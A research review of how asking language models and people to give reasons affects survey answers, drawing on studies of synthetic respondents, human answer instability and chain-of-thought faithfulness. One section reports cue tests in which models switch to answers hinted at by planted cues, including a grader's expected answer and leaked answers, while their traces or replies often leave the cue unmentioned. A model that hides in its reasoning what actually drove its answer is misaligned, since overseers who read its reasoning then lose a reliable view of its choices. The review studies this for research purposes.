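Language models tend to exaggerate a profile's influence on answers even when they aren't asked to justify them. *Answering the persona, not the person* compares the answers of 14,000 Europeans with those of models given each person's attributes. The attributes explained about 19% of the variance in people's answers. In the models' answers, the variance explained by the attributes equaled 62% of the total human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

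The models' answers were therefore closer to the estimated average human answer for a profile than the real respondents' answers were, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 compared with 0.44. But they correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the particular people the models stood in for.

Comparing only the overall spread of answers can miss this problem. The study's figures imply that Gemini's answers had about 89% as much variance as the human answers, but most of Gemini's variance was between profiles, while most human variance is between people with the same profile. Running the model repeatedly added little of this missing variation. The variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profiles left unexplained.

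The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in American data. Its report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) says that synthetic surveys based on digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. These findings describe synthetic surveys as a whole, not the effect of asking models to justify their answers.

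They do suggest how giving reasons could make matters worse. A model asked to explain the answer of a 70-year-old rural Republican may write about age, place and party because the prompt contains little else. The reason would then strengthen the link between profile and answer, which is already too strong. The profiles in the German study included hundreds of earlier answers, which gave the model more facts about each individual to reason from. That might be why reasoning improved the ranking of individuals, but the gains did not grow steadily with the amount of information, so the explanation is uncertain.

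### Wider repeats and narrower populations

Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning made a model's repeated descriptions of itself more variable, whereas Moon and colleagues suggest that it makes simulated populations less variable. Both can be true because they concern different parts of the total variance. The law of total variance, which separated prompt sensitivity from sampling noise, also divides the variance in simulated people's answers into the average variance between runs for the same person and the variance between different people's average answers. Reasoning could increase the first and reduce the second, as in this invented example on a five-point scale.

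| Variance | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs for the same person | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Between different people's average answers | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Here each simulated person's answers become less repeatable, but answers across the simulated population vary less. An experiment on a model's own personality has only one respondent, so it can detect only the change in the first row. A comparison between a simulated and a real population depends on the total spread and on where the answers are centred.

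In the vaccine study, low consistency across repeated runs did not mean high variance across respondents. GPT-5.4-mini was the least consistent of the three models when Huang and Lee repeated a prompt, but its predictions had only about a quarter of the variance of the real answers on both questions. Using its most common answer over ten runs did not cause this, since one randomly drawn run per respondent gave almost the same figure. Claude was nearly perfectly consistent, yet its predictions about vaccine safety had 1.64 times the variance of the real answers.

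The two experiments on reasoning also differ in design. Tosato and colleagues let the models write a new reasoning trace for each item about themselves, while Moon and colleagues had them write one background note about someone else. The difference in variance therefore shows only that both findings can be true, not why they differ.

To find out, researchers would need to give the same model the same profiles and items in both the direct-choice and reason-first formats, run each profile several times, and report the variance between people's averages separately from the variance between runs. Moon and colleagues already have such data for their background notes, with five runs for every participant and promotion, but they pooled the runs into one distribution. With only five runs, the variance between people's averages would need a small correction, because an average of five runs still contains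 one fifth of the variance between runs.

Human respondents also need to answer the same questions more than once. Two people with the same profile may answer differently because they hold different views or because one of them happened to tick a different box that day, and a single survey cannot distinguish these causes. Toubia and colleagues' dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) could help, because it covers more than 2,000 people and its final wave repeats tasks from earlier ones. If people usually give the same answer again, most of the disagreement between people with the same profile reflects lasting differences.

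The standard for a good simulation therefore depends on the profile. A model given only someone's age, sex and party cannot distinguish people who share them, so any disagreement among those people has to come from differences between runs, and reasons that vary between runs could help. A digital twin given hundreds of a person's earlier answers should differ from other twins because of lasting differences between the people, and its answers should vary between runs only about as much as that person's do on a retest.

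## What giving reasons does to human respondents

People also change their answers when researchers ask them the same question twice, and social scientists have debated the cause since the 1940s. If the cause is carelessness, having to give a reason may make people pay attention, but if people hold conflicting views, it may only change which of those views they express.

### Why people change their answers

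The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on major political issues and choose an option almost at random to oblige the interviewer. He called such answers non-attitudes. In interviews two years apart, only about 65% of Americans stayed on the same side of a typical issue, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse's model divided the public into people with fixed opinions and people who answered as if tossing a coin. On that model, 65% would mean that 30% had a fixed opinion and 70% did not, since half of the 70% would repeat their answer by chance. The model fitted an abstract item about government and private enterprise almost perfectly but fitted the other items less well.

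Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people hold a mix of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and answer by averaging the few that come to mind at the time. They reject the idea that people have either a fixed opinion or none. In May 1987, a teacher told the study's interviewers that the country faced an educational crisis and needed higher government spending. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

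This theory predicts that people will answer more consistently if they think of more considerations. Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour higher spending. If only one comes to mind in each interview, the person will give the same answer in two interviews with probability 0.68. If three come to mind independently and the person goes with the majority, the probability is 0.81, and with five it is 0.89. But if the person's considerations are evenly split, the probability stays at 0.5 however many come to mind.

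*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides careful answering into four stages. A respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgement from them and matches it to an option. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that people who find this too demanding may "satisfice", or settle for an answer that seems good enough. They might choose the first reasonable option or agree with whatever statement they are given.

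Requiring a reason may not prevent satisficing, because people can easily find reasons for either side. *Measurement*, a text on ageing and self-reports, gives the example of a question about whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to get. Someone who considers "easier" first may think of a good argument for it and choose it without considering the alternative.

### How often people change a binary answer

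Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, provide the best recent measurements of how often people change their answer to a question with two options. They ran 59 surveys over three years and used 53 of them for this estimate. Respondents usually chose between two invented political candidates described by attributes such as party, age and education. They then made several similar choices, often three, before seeing the original pair again.

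On average, 23.0% of respondents changed their answer, so repeat agreement was 0.77. The researchers found a similar rate in a 1948 study that asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. Between 11% and 33% had changed their answer, allowing for people who dropped out.

Respondents in the new surveys gave the two answers only moments apart, so they are unlikely to have changed their views in between. They also seem not to have remembered the question. In an earlier study with the same design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. Jenke and King (2026) add in their supplementary appendix that people who said they remembered the candidates were no better at recalling which one they had chosen.

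According to the appendix, the two candidates usually swapped places in the second showing, so the 23% includes any option-order effect. The nearest equivalent test for a model would therefore reverse the options rather than repeat an identical prompt.

A rate of 23% fits both Converse's picture and a very different one. If 54% of people always gave the same answer and 46% tossed a coin, as in Converse's picture, 23% would change their answer. The same share would change if everyone had a preferred candidate and chose that candidate 87% of the time, since 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 is about 0.23. Two answers per person cannot distinguish these cases. Four answers could, but only with a large sample, because 60% of people would be fully consistent in the first case and 57% in the second.

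Jenke and King tested whether poor questions caused the instability. Improving the wording of four items from a national election survey did not significantly change it. Showing people the same priming question before both choices did not either, although a priming question about candidates' ages changed how often people chose the first candidate by 11.3 percentage points the first time they saw the choice. Even when the candidates differed on all six attributes, about 20% of respondents changed their answer, so similar options cannot explain most of the instability.

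They conclude that much of it comes from "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning randomness in people themselves. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote in four races. Choosing A every time gives the best expected result, but 45% of respondents mixed their votes. Across eight such experiments, the average was 50.5%. This is good evidence that people don't always choose the option they believe is better, but weaker evidence of randomness, because someone who splits four votes may be hedging on purpose.

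### Response time and preoccupation

Jenke and King found that respondents who spent about two seconds on a choice changed their answer roughly half the time, as if they were tossing a coin. The rate fell to 22% among those who took about ten seconds and then levelled off. To test whether time was the cause, they randomly assigned people a limit of two, four, six or eight seconds, or no limit. People changed their answer about 50% of the time when they had two seconds and 26% of the time when they had six.

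If requiring a reason works by slowing people down, it should help those who would otherwise rush and do little for those who already take ten seconds to answer.

The pattern is the opposite across items, because harder questions take longer and produce less stable answers. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale, although seven options also leave more room for small changes than two.

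Some people are less able to concentrate. Jenke and King asked respondents how preoccupied they had been, just before the survey, with worries such as their partner, job, health or money. About a third (33.8%) said they had been very or fairly preoccupied. Those who were not preoccupied at all spent 18.7 seconds on the question, and 21% of them changed their answer. Very preoccupied people spent nearly five seconds less, and the share who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher. Preoccupied people also changed their answers more often on four items about abortion, so the link extends beyond choices between candidates.

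The evidence on preoccupation is correlational because the researchers did not randomly assign it. Mind-wandering, which 26.3% of respondents reported, was associated with 10.1 points more instability. In two surveys, the researchers tried to control mind-wandering by asking people to write about what preoccupied them, hoping this would help them set it aside, but it made no significant difference.

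Factors other than attention also affect whether people answer a question consistently. Jenke and King used webcams to track people's gaze as they saw the same question twice. The more a person's way of looking over the question differed between the two showings, the more likely they were to change their answer. This fits Zaller and Feldman's view that a person can approach the same question differently at different times.

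### Thinking before answering

Zaller and Feldman's 1987 experiment resembles a comparison of the choice-first and reason-first formats. Interviewers asked 457 Americans about government job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and repeated the questions a month later with 360 respondents. A random half answered each item and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half, in the "stop-and-think" condition, heard each item and discussed its main ideas before answering. On job guarantees, for example, they said what came to mind about the government ensuring a good standard of living, and then about letting people get ahead on their own.

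The stop-and-think questions brought more considerations to mind. Respondents made about 3.7 relevant comments per item, compared with 2.9 in the other group, and roughly 75% showed some ambivalence, compared with 36% to 48%. Zaller and Feldman expected this wider search to make answers more reliable. The table shows the correlations between people's answers in the two interviews, by level of political knowledge.

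| Political awareness | Item | Answer first | Stop and think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Job guarantees | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Low | Government services | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Low | Aid to black Americans | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Middle | Job guarantees | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Middle | Government services | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Middle | Aid to black Americans | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| High | Job guarantees | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| High | Government services | 0.61 | 0.58 |
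| High | Aid to black Americans | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Eight of the nine correlations were lower when people thought first. The one increase, from 0.70 to 0.86, is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The comparison is seriously flawed because only the answer-first version explicitly let people say that they had no interest in the issue. Among the least aware respondents, 38% gave no opinion in that version, compared with 4% in the stop-and-think version. The stop-and-think group therefore included more people with weak opinions, who would probably have been less consistent anyway. Among highly aware people, the gap in no-opinion rates and the drop in reliability were both smaller.

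The experiment did find one benefit among the most aware 40% of respondents. Their general views on social welfare predicted their answers twice as strongly after they stopped to think, with the regression coefficient rising from 0.62 to 1.24. This finding is more convincing because the flaw in the design should have made it less likely. Thinking first seems to have brought informed people's answers closer to their general views without making the answers more repeatable. Kour and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers became more consistent across items on a topic but less consistent across runs.

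### Analysing one's reasons

The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that asking people to explain their preferences can make those preferences worse predictors of what they later do or enjoy. In a 1991 experiment by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Some listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating them. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the rankings of trained tasters, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

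Wilson and Schooler studied how students chose university courses. According to AcaWiki's summary of the work, *Thinking Too Much*, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to register for the highly rated courses. Students who had to rate all the information about the courses chose even less well.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that the reasons people can easily put into words are not always the ones that matter. Someone may like a Monet painting but, when asked why, think mainly that a haystack is a dull subject and that some of the colours are unpleasant. They may then adopt, at least for a while, the more negative opinion these reasons imply. In the experiment, students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home chose a different type from the other students and were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

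This explanation builds on *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argues that people often can't observe the causes of their own responses. Instead, they rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a response.

These experiments did not measure whether people give the same answer when asked again. If the haystack came to mind every time, a person could keep giving the same negative rating, and it would still be a poor guide to how much they enjoyed the painting. However, the poster study suggests that the effect of giving reasons wears off. Someone who gives reasons in one interview but not the next may therefore answer differently, even if their answers would be stable when the format stayed the same.

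### Expecting to justify an answer

Expecting to have to explain an answer can affect people's thinking before they give any reason. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Philip Tetlock asked students for their thoughts on controversial political issues. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, and others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Students shifted their opinions towards the other person's when they knew that person's politics, and considered the issues from more sides when they didn't.

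In another experiment from the same year, reported in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Tetlock had participants judge a murder case and varied the order of the evidence. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. This bias disappeared when participants knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, but not when they learned this afterwards.

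A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concludes that only some kinds of accountability lead to more careful thinking. People need to know they will be accountable before they form an opinion. The audience should be well informed and interested in accuracy, and people should not know its views. A text box marked "please explain your answer" meets few of these conditions, especially in an anonymous survey, where respondents may doubt that anyone will read what they write.

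### Thinking aloud and explaining

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon predicted in 1980 that thinking aloud during a task would leave people's performance unchanged, but that explaining would alter it. Thinking aloud only requires people to say whatever passes through their minds as they work, while explaining requires them to produce reasons they might not otherwise have thought of.

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both tended to slow people down.

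The meta-analysis can be reconciled with Wilson's results because the tasks were different. Explaining an answer to a reasoning problem can expose a mistake because the problem has a correct answer, but people have no such check when they explain why they like a jam or hold a political opinion. Zaller and Feldman's stop-and-think questions also went beyond thinking aloud by directing people to particular parts of the issue. The meta-analysis therefore gives little reason to expect that explanations will make opinion answers more reliable.

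### Defending answers they had not given

People can also give convincing reasons for an answer that isn't theirs. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), a survey of 160 people on moral principles or current issues. Participants rated 12 statements on a sheet attached to a clipboard. When they turned the page, a hidden strip with some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning underneath. A person who had agreed that the government should not monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should.

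Hall and colleagues asked participants to read out and explain some of their questionnaire answers, including two that the researchers had secretly reversed. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. In addition, 53% argued clearly for the opposite of at least one of their original answers. The researchers call this failure to notice a changed choice "choice blindness".

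Some participants may have noticed a change and not mentioned it, so the figures could overstate how many were unaware. Even so, a clear explanation after an answer is poor evidence that the person holds a firm view or chose the answer for that reason. The experiment is weaker evidence about the reason-first format, in which people have no recorded answer to defend.

### How far the comparison with models goes

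Memory is an important difference between people and models. When Jenke and King's surveys repeated an item moments later, people did not seem to remember it. A model has no access to its earlier answer in a fresh conversation but has an exact record of it in a running one, so a human retest is more like asking the model again in a fresh conversation. Conversation history made DeepSeek-R1 much less consistent but made most of the models without reasoning traces more consistent.

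It is harder to judge whether models have stable attitudes outside the questionnaire than whether people do. Researchers can compare people's answers with their later choices and satisfaction, as Wilson and colleagues did. Models do have stable tendencies over many runs of one prompt, but these can change with the format.

Inconsistent answers from people and from models can follow the same formula. Jenke and King describe "probability matching", in which a person who thinks Candidate A has a 70% chance of being better chooses A 70% of the time. A model that gives "A" a probability of 0.70 does the same at temperature 1, and in both cases two answers to the same question agree with probability 0.58. This is only an analogy, because a shared formula does not imply a shared cause. A researcher can remove the model's sampling noise by setting the temperature to 0, but there is no equivalent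 setting for a person.

The comparison between people and models is weakest on effort and fatigue. A person with two seconds to answer may not finish reading the question, and requiring a reason could help by making them go back to it. A model processes the whole item even when it replies with a single digit, and it has no worries competing for its attention. Extra time made hurried people more consistent, but more reasoning made GPT-OSS less consistent on personality items, although it can make a model more accurate on difficult problems. Models favour certain option positions, as people who satisfice do, but this does not show that models are saving effort.

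Accountability has no clear equivalent in language models either, since only the wording of the prompt indicates that an answer must be justified. In Cai and colleagues' housing survey, asking for a reason after the choice hardly changed the answers of two of the three models, so advance notice that they would have to explain had little effect on them.

The strongest evidence that giving reasons affects people and models similarly is that it brings up new considerations in both. Stop-and-think questions led people to mention more considerations, and in the housing survey, models that gave reasons before choosing wrote more about distance than those that explained afterwards. Answers often changed as well. Most of Zaller and Feldman's retest correlations were lower when people thought first, and Kour and colleagues found lower reliability in nine of ten models that had to reason first. The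 missing "no interest" option makes the human result less certain, and neither study shows that the new considerations caused the drop.

Jenke and King also used Claude to simulate 1,500 respondents who matched their human sample on characteristics such as age, education and party, and gave them the same survey on 11 questions. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the people did. The researchers ran this test mainly to check that bots had not contaminated their sample, and they did not vary whether anyone had to give a reason. The result does suggest that requiring reasons has less room to reduce inconsistency in such a model than in people.

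## What a model's written reasons reveal about its choice

When a model has to justify every answer, the reasons it writes may not explain why it chose as it did. There are three separate questions about each reason: whether it fits the selected option, whether it mentions what caused the selection, and whether it resembles the reasons people give.

Suppose a model tends to pick the last option listed, and the invented item "I plan a task before I start it" has the options "agree" and "disagree", in that order.

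| Option listed last | Reason the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | A plan exposes gaps in a request early. | Agree |
| Disagree | A short task hardly needs a plan. | Disagree |

Each reason fits its answer, and a person could have written either. But the two prompts differ only in the order of the options, so the order caused the change, and the model didn't mention it in either reason. If the model wrote each reason before its answer, though, the order could have influenced the reason, which could then have determined the answer.

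### Whether the reason fits the answer

A researcher can test whether a reason fits an answer by showing someone only the reason and asking them to guess the answer. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) did this in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, using opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. Models reasoned about how a group of Americans, such as liberals, would most often answer, and then gave that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw the question and the reasoning, but not the group, and chose an answer. Its choice matched GPT-4.1's answer in 95.7% of cases and Llama 3 8B's in 79.1%.

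The researchers call this faithfulness, but both reasons in the table above would pass the test without mentioning the cause. The test is also lenient. In the paper's example, the reasoning opens with "As a liberal", which reveals the group that Claude was not supposed to know.

A sound reason can still be a poor fit for the model's choice. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with rewards for correct predictions, which raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 72.3% but lowered the fit from 79.1% to 70.3%. They also read 20 mismatched cases from a second dataset, on moral dilemmas, and in all of them the model had considered several perspectives. Reasoning that weighs both sides makes the choice harder for a reader to infer than a one-sided argument does.

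In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), models with an assigned moral value answered a political questionnaire with brief reasons, and GPT-4o rated how well the reasons reflected that value. For utilitarianism, the average rating was between 3.3 and 4.3 out of 5, depending on the role in the prompt. The models evidently wrote about their assigned value, but they could have done so even if that value had no effect on their answers.

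Some models' reasons fit their choices poorly. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas. A judge model sorted the justifications into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Justifications and actions were clearly associated (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61). But GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often used high-stage arguments to defend actions that the researchers matched to a lower stage. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than a plain contradiction would be, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same action with reasons from several stages.

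### Adding a cue and looking for it in the trace

To find out whether a reason mentions the cause, researchers need to know the cause, so they supply one. They ask a question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the cue:

acknowledgement rate = (switches in which the trace acknowledges the cue) / (all switches to the cued answer).

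*CRoS* (2026) adds some safeguards. The cue always suggests a wrong answer, and the model must have answered correctly without it. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the cued answer by guessing.

Miles Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These features changed models' answers but never appeared in the written reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

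In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly academic or scientific. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, at temperature 0. The five text cues led models to switch to the cued answer 10,276 times.

He measured acknowledgement in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A separate procedure searched the trace for words related to the cue, such as "professor", and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The overall acknowledgement rates were 69.7% and 82.6%, respectively.

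| Model | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
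| ERNIE 4.5 21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

Model size did not predict the rate well, and newer models in the DeepSeek and Qwen families did better than older ones. Qwen 3.5 27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young considers the models' ranking stable across the two. DeepSeek-R1's rate is about twice what Chen's team reported. Young suggests this is because his cues were more explicit, his judging criteria were broader and the model may have been updated.

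The rates also varied widely between cues.

| What the cue claimed | Switches | Claude as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
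| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor probably comes from traces that mention the professor's opinion but then give other reasons for the same answer. A keyword search counts these as acknowledgements, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the opinion may not. Young suggests that models acknowledge cues that involve breaking rules more often because training encourages them to flag ethical problems.

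Some switches may have been unrelated to the cue. Almost any edit can reverse an answer when two options are nearly tied, as the earlier example at temperature 0 showed. Young's sixth cue only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If accidental switches were equally common with the earlier-conversation cue, they would make up 186 of its 650 switches. The acknowledgement rate among the other 464 could then be as high as 50%, instead of 35.5%.

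Words related to the cue appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of visible replies. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that many replies may have been too short to mention the cue, since the prompt asked the models to select one answer and did not ask them to justify it. Either way, a researcher who reads only the reply can miss influences that appear in the trace.

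### Editing the trace

Another way to test whether written reasoning affects a model's answer is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues shortened reasoning from Claude models, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this research and reports that reasoning tends to reflect the real process when a model needs it to perform the task, but that models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

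Editing and cue tests can give opposite results for the same written reason. In the planning example, a researcher could keep "agree" in last place but replace the model's reason with "A short task hardly needs a plan". If the model then disagreed, its original reason would pass the editing test, because the answer depended on it. The original reason would still fail the cue test, because it didn't mention the order of the options, which had led the model to write it.

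Writing a reason can affect a model's answers to opinion questions, even though few questionnaire items require reasoning in the way a calculation does. In Cai and colleagues' housing survey, writing the reason before the choice changed many of Qwen's and Gemma's answers.

### What carries over to opinion items

The cue test is easier to interpret when questions have correct answers. If a model knows the right answer but switches to a wrong one suggested by a cue, the cue is the obvious explanation. An opinion item has no correct answer, and the model may have changed its answer even without the cue.

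Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 40 of 100 runs without a cue and in 60 of 100 with one. If the cue never pushed the model away from agreeing, it caused 20 of the 60 agreements, but nobody can tell which 20. Suppose 15 of the 60 traces mention the cue. The acknowledgement rate is 75% if all 15 come from runs that the cue changed, and 0% if none do. A test on opinion items therefore needs many runs of each prompt, and even then it may give only a wide range for the acknowledgement rate.

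The cues also differ, since a professor's view is relevant evidence about a scientific fact but not about whether a model plans its tasks. In questionnaires, the more common influences are the order of the options and the model's own earlier answers. Young's closest equivalents are the reordered list and the claim about an earlier conversation. He left the first out of the comparison because it changed so few answers, and the second had the lowest acknowledgement rate. His overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7% is therefore probably too high for questionnaires, although the exact figures are unlikely to transfer.

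*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that doesn't need a correct answer. The researcher changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. If a model's stated reason for opposing a housing project is that the project is too close, moving it farther away should increase the model's support. The test is harder to apply to a statement such as "I plan a task before I start it", which contains few details to change. It can also miss influences that don't appear in the written reasoning, such as the order of the options.

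### Explanations requested after a questionnaire

In their study of Russian-language questionnaires, Fedorinina and colleagues also collected 1,976 explanations from the models. After each completed questionnaire, they showed the model the original prompt and its answers and told it to analyse how it had arrived at them. Each explanation therefore covers a whole questionnaire and could not have influenced its answers.

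An algorithm sorted the explanations into seven clusters, and an expert with a background in psychology then read the clusters. Common themes were that the model had simulated a balanced person, lacked personal experience and had tried to avoid contradictions. The researchers suggest that models construct an "average" psychological profile from their training data.

Some of these themes were already in the request. Fedorinina and colleagues asked the models how they had modelled emotions and which limitations of a language model had affected the result. They removed stock phrases about limitations before clustering, but answers to those questions would still mention simulated feelings and a lack of experience. They also say they do not claim a causal link between the explanations and the models' internal computations.

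Some claims in the explanations can be checked against the answers. For example, o4-mini wrote that it had no real self on which to base preferences and was not allowed to lie, so it had always answered "1". The answer sheet would show whether it had. Reverse-keyed items can be used to check claims about avoiding contradictions. Such checks can show whether an explanation describes the answers correctly, but not why the model gave them.

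### Reasoning about people with mental illness

In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models short descriptions of invented people, some with symptoms of a condition such as schizophrenia or depression and some with only ordinary troubles. The models then answered questions such as how willing they would be to have the person as a neighbour, giving their reasoning before the answer. The researchers work at BetterHelp, an online therapy company that also funded the study.

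In one condition, the models gave only the letter of an option. In another, they first reasoned in a scratchpad. The paper describes a short rationale that also comes before the answer, but the prompt template puts it after. If the models followed the template, then of the two, only the scratchpad could have affected their choice.

Two clinical psychologists developed a list of stigmatising ideas, and Claude Opus 4.5 used it to tag the models' reasoning. The models expressed stigma more often in their reasoning than in the options they chose. One model, for example, answered that it would accept a woman with depression marrying into the family because her condition was treatable. This reason fits the answer but implies that an untreatable condition would justify rejecting her.

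The gap between stigma in the answers and stigma in the reasoning depends partly on how each was scored. An answer counted as stigmatising only if it fell on the unfavourable half of the scale, and "do not know" never did. Reasoning counted as stigmatising if any passage showed even low stigma. When Sankar and colleagues required at least moderate stigma in the reasoning, the gap remained for most models, but the two rates were similar for the Llama models.

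Models also chose less stigmatising options when they reasoned first. This is good evidence that the request for reasoning changed the answers, but the tags do not show which passages were responsible. The researchers could have tested this on the open-weight models by deleting a stigmatising sentence from the scratchpad and letting the model continue. The comparison with letter-only answers is less clear for the GPT-OSS and DeepSeek models, which could produce hidden reasoning even when asked for only a letter.

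Telling a model to act as a therapist generally led it to choose less stigmatising options but give more stigmatising reasoning, often because it treated everyday worries as symptoms. A researcher would therefore reach different conclusions about the therapist role depending on whether they read the chosen options or the reasoning.

### Model reasons compared with human ones

The models in the stigma study never described mental illness as hopeless or as a moral failing, although both ideas are well documented in people. Sankar and colleagues caution that different questions might have elicited these ideas. The study had no human participants, so it can't directly compare the models with people.

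*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared explanations from people and GPT-4.1. It used 12 website and app tests in which 3,431 people had clicked where they would go to complete a task. Many of them then answered open-ended questions about their choice. The researchers work for a company that runs such tests, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

Semantic diversity, measured as the average distance between the meanings of two responses on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.76 for people and 0.70 for GPT-4.1 (p = 0.011). The human responses also averaged more words (13.3 compared with 9.1), but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

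These figures come from prompts that asked GPT-4.1 to answer for a whole group at once. When Kuric and colleagues had it simulate one person at a time, as survey simulations usually do, diversity fell to 0.30 and the average length rose to 33.7 words. The finding that models write shorter explanations therefore depends on the prompt, but diversity was lower with both kinds of prompt. Using GPT-5.2 did not help, as diversity was 0.67 without reasoning and 0.64 with it.

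People mentioned past experiences, feelings, options they had considered but not clicked, and things they had learned from earlier tasks. GPT-4.1's comments were mostly general ones about visible elements, and some were complaints about problems a still image cannot have, such as slow loading.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an open-ended survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. Language models' answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for people's answers. But the models' answers were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for people's. People asked for their data to be deleted almost three times as often as the models did. Counting the themes in each answer would make the models look more varied than people, even though the models' variety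 is mostly within each answer.

A reasoning trace resembles people's thoughts during a task more than their explanations afterwards. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks by ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems, and asked GPT-4.1 to produce the next remark as a novice would. The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and stayed closer to what had come before. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote a nearly complete solution. This tendency grew stronger when the model had more information about the problem. Borchers and colleagues attribute the difference partly to training on polished solutions and partly to the limits of human working memory, which models do not share.

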